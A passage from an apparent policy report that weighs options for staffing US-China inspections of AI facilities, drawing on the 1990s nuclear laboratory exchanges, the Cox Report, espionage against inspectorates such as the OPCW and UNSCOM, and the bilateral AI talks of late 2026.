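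The distrust is mutual. The United States would not rely on a report signed by a Huawei chip, and American inspectors might not be allowed to test one. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because the chips probably depended on American technology obtained without a licence. An American specialist might therefore need permission from Washington as well as Beijing to run a test program in a Chinese data centre. Neither country would have to trust the other's chips if inspections relied on taps, guards and simple computers, but both would have to accept a slower and less complete system.

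### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

American and Chinese weapons scientists have tried to build verification tools together before. Sig Hecker, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, visited China in 1994, and the two countries' nuclear laboratories began technical exchanges. The participants included Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia from the United States, and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They worked on unclassified subjects such as verifying compliance with arms control agreements and keeping count of nuclear material. In July 1998, at an institute in Beijing, they demonstrated methods of protecting and tracking such material.

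The exchanges ended the next year. The Cox Report, published by a committee of the House of Representatives on 25 May 1999, concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, one of the most modern. It described visits and exchanges between scientists as one of China's ways of collecting secrets. The report was not the only reason for the break, since China had suspended arms control talks with the United States earlier that month, after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade.

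American intelligence agencies had given a more cautious judgment in April. They agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But they couldn't tell whether China had full designs, or how much of its progress came from spying compared with published material, conversations with foreign scientists and its own research.

Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in a Stanford University assessment edited by Michael May, a former director of Livermore, called the Cox Report's language inflammatory and found some of its allegations poorly supported. China's State Council Information Office published a rebuttal in July, arguing that much of the supposedly secret information was publicly available and that Chinese scientists had developed the weapons themselves. China had an obvious interest in disputing the report that Johnston,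 Panofsky and colleagues did not share.

The dates are the best reason to doubt that the exchanges caused the most serious loss. The Chinese document that alarmed American investigators with its details of the W-88 warhead was dated 1988, six years before Hecker's visit. No public evidence links the leak to the exchange programme, which did not cover warhead design.

The accusations reached people who had nothing to do with verification. In December 1999 the US government arrested Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, and held him for nine months, mostly in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, mishandling classified information, and the judge apologized for his treatment. Chinese-born researchers at an American AI developer could reasonably fear similar suspicion if Chinese inspectors visited and a secret later appeared in Beijing.

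An AI agreement would face the same danger, since a theft by hackers or an employee could discredit inspectors who had done nothing wrong. The agreement could require a government to show some connection between a theft and an inspection before suspending visits. A government under pressure at home might ignore this requirement, but it would then be the one breaking the agreement.

The two countries later resumed cooperation on protecting civilian nuclear material, and a joint training centre opened near Beijing in 2016. But the US weapons laboratories are now harder for Chinese visitors to enter than they were in the 1990s. In December 2024 Congress barred citizens of China and several other countries from the non-public parts of those laboratories unless officials grant a waiver.

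### Each other's inspectors, a secretariat or a third country

Inspections of AI facilities could use American and Chinese officials, the staff of an international organisation, or people from countries that both sides accept.

| Inspectors | Who might learn the host's secrets | Best protection |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's nationals | The rival government | Escorts, vetting and the threat of equal treatment |
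| An international secretariat | Member states, and anyone who recruits its staff or hacks its files | Need-to-know rules and records that stay on site |
| Third-country nationals | Their own governments, and either rival through them | A veto for both sides |

The main advantage of having the United States and China send their own nationals to inspect each other's facilities is that the host knows whom the inspectors serve and can prepare for them as it would for a known intelligence service. But the inspectors would report straight to the government best able to use any secret they noticed. They are therefore a reasonable choice for counting chips or following cables, but a poor one for reading training code.

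Daley proposes a technical secretariat governed by both countries. National laws would require developers and cloud companies to keep records that would reveal tampering, and the secretariat would compare narrow reports on chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring. It would request managed access only if the evidence suggested a violation. The United States and China would admit fewer of each other's officials, and a disputed finding would not come from the rival alone.

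Intelligence services can penetrate a secretariat, as they did UNSCOM. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in their car for breaking into its wireless network. In 2004 The Washington Post reported that the United States had intercepted dozens of phone calls between Iranian diplomats and Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. An AI secretariat would be a more tempting target because it would hold information about several countries' developers.

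A large staff would add to the risk. If each of 100 employees had an independent 1 percent chance of secretly working for a government, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent. Hosts would have to assume that someone on the staff was disloyal and limit what any one person could see. Short contracts would make secrets harder to protect, because a departing AI inspector could take a job with a host's competitor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already drives experienced people away.

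The United States and China have some experience with third-country inspectors. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, teams from four supposedly neutral countries watched ports for banned deliveries of weapons and extra troops. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. South Korean and American officials accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of spying, and in 1956 the UN Command made the teams leave their posts in the South.

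A mutual veto over third-country inspectors would prevent either side from choosing its own allies, but it would leave few candidates. Many of the people able to judge a large training run have worked for American or Chinese companies, and a country without a leading developer might want the secrets for itself. Third-country inspectors would be most useful for narrow tasks, such as comparing chip serial numbers with production records, where they could give the other side a total without handing over the list.

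### What the two governments were discussing in late 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade talks (Qin, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The negotiators kept American chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). This made it easier to agree on other things, but an inspection agreement would have to address export controls once inspectors asked for chip serial numbers.

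The resulting commitments are modest. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent added on 10 November that he expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. This would not require inspectors, because developers can share a testing method without letting anyone else run it on their models.

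A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A Huxiu commentary says it is also unsettled whether one country could decide alone that an incident was serious enough to report. It describes China as insisting on equal treatment so that the United States can't define a serious incident by itself. The two countries would have the same argument over what counts as grounds for an inspection, and much more would be at stake.

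On 19 November Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention inspections. Trump said they had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times. In September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

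China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this position in September while saying China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). A UN inspectorate would fit that position better than teams of American officials.

On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. His remarks in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) cover independent evaluation of powerful systems and openness about serious incidents, but not inspections of facilities. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls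 for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Verification could eventually involve inspectors, but Guterres has no power to send them, and the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution to do so.

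Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The promise of testing gives no government a right to inspect another's facilities, though it could give American companies some practice in admitting outsiders.

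Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and they still disagree about the chips that any inspector would have to count.
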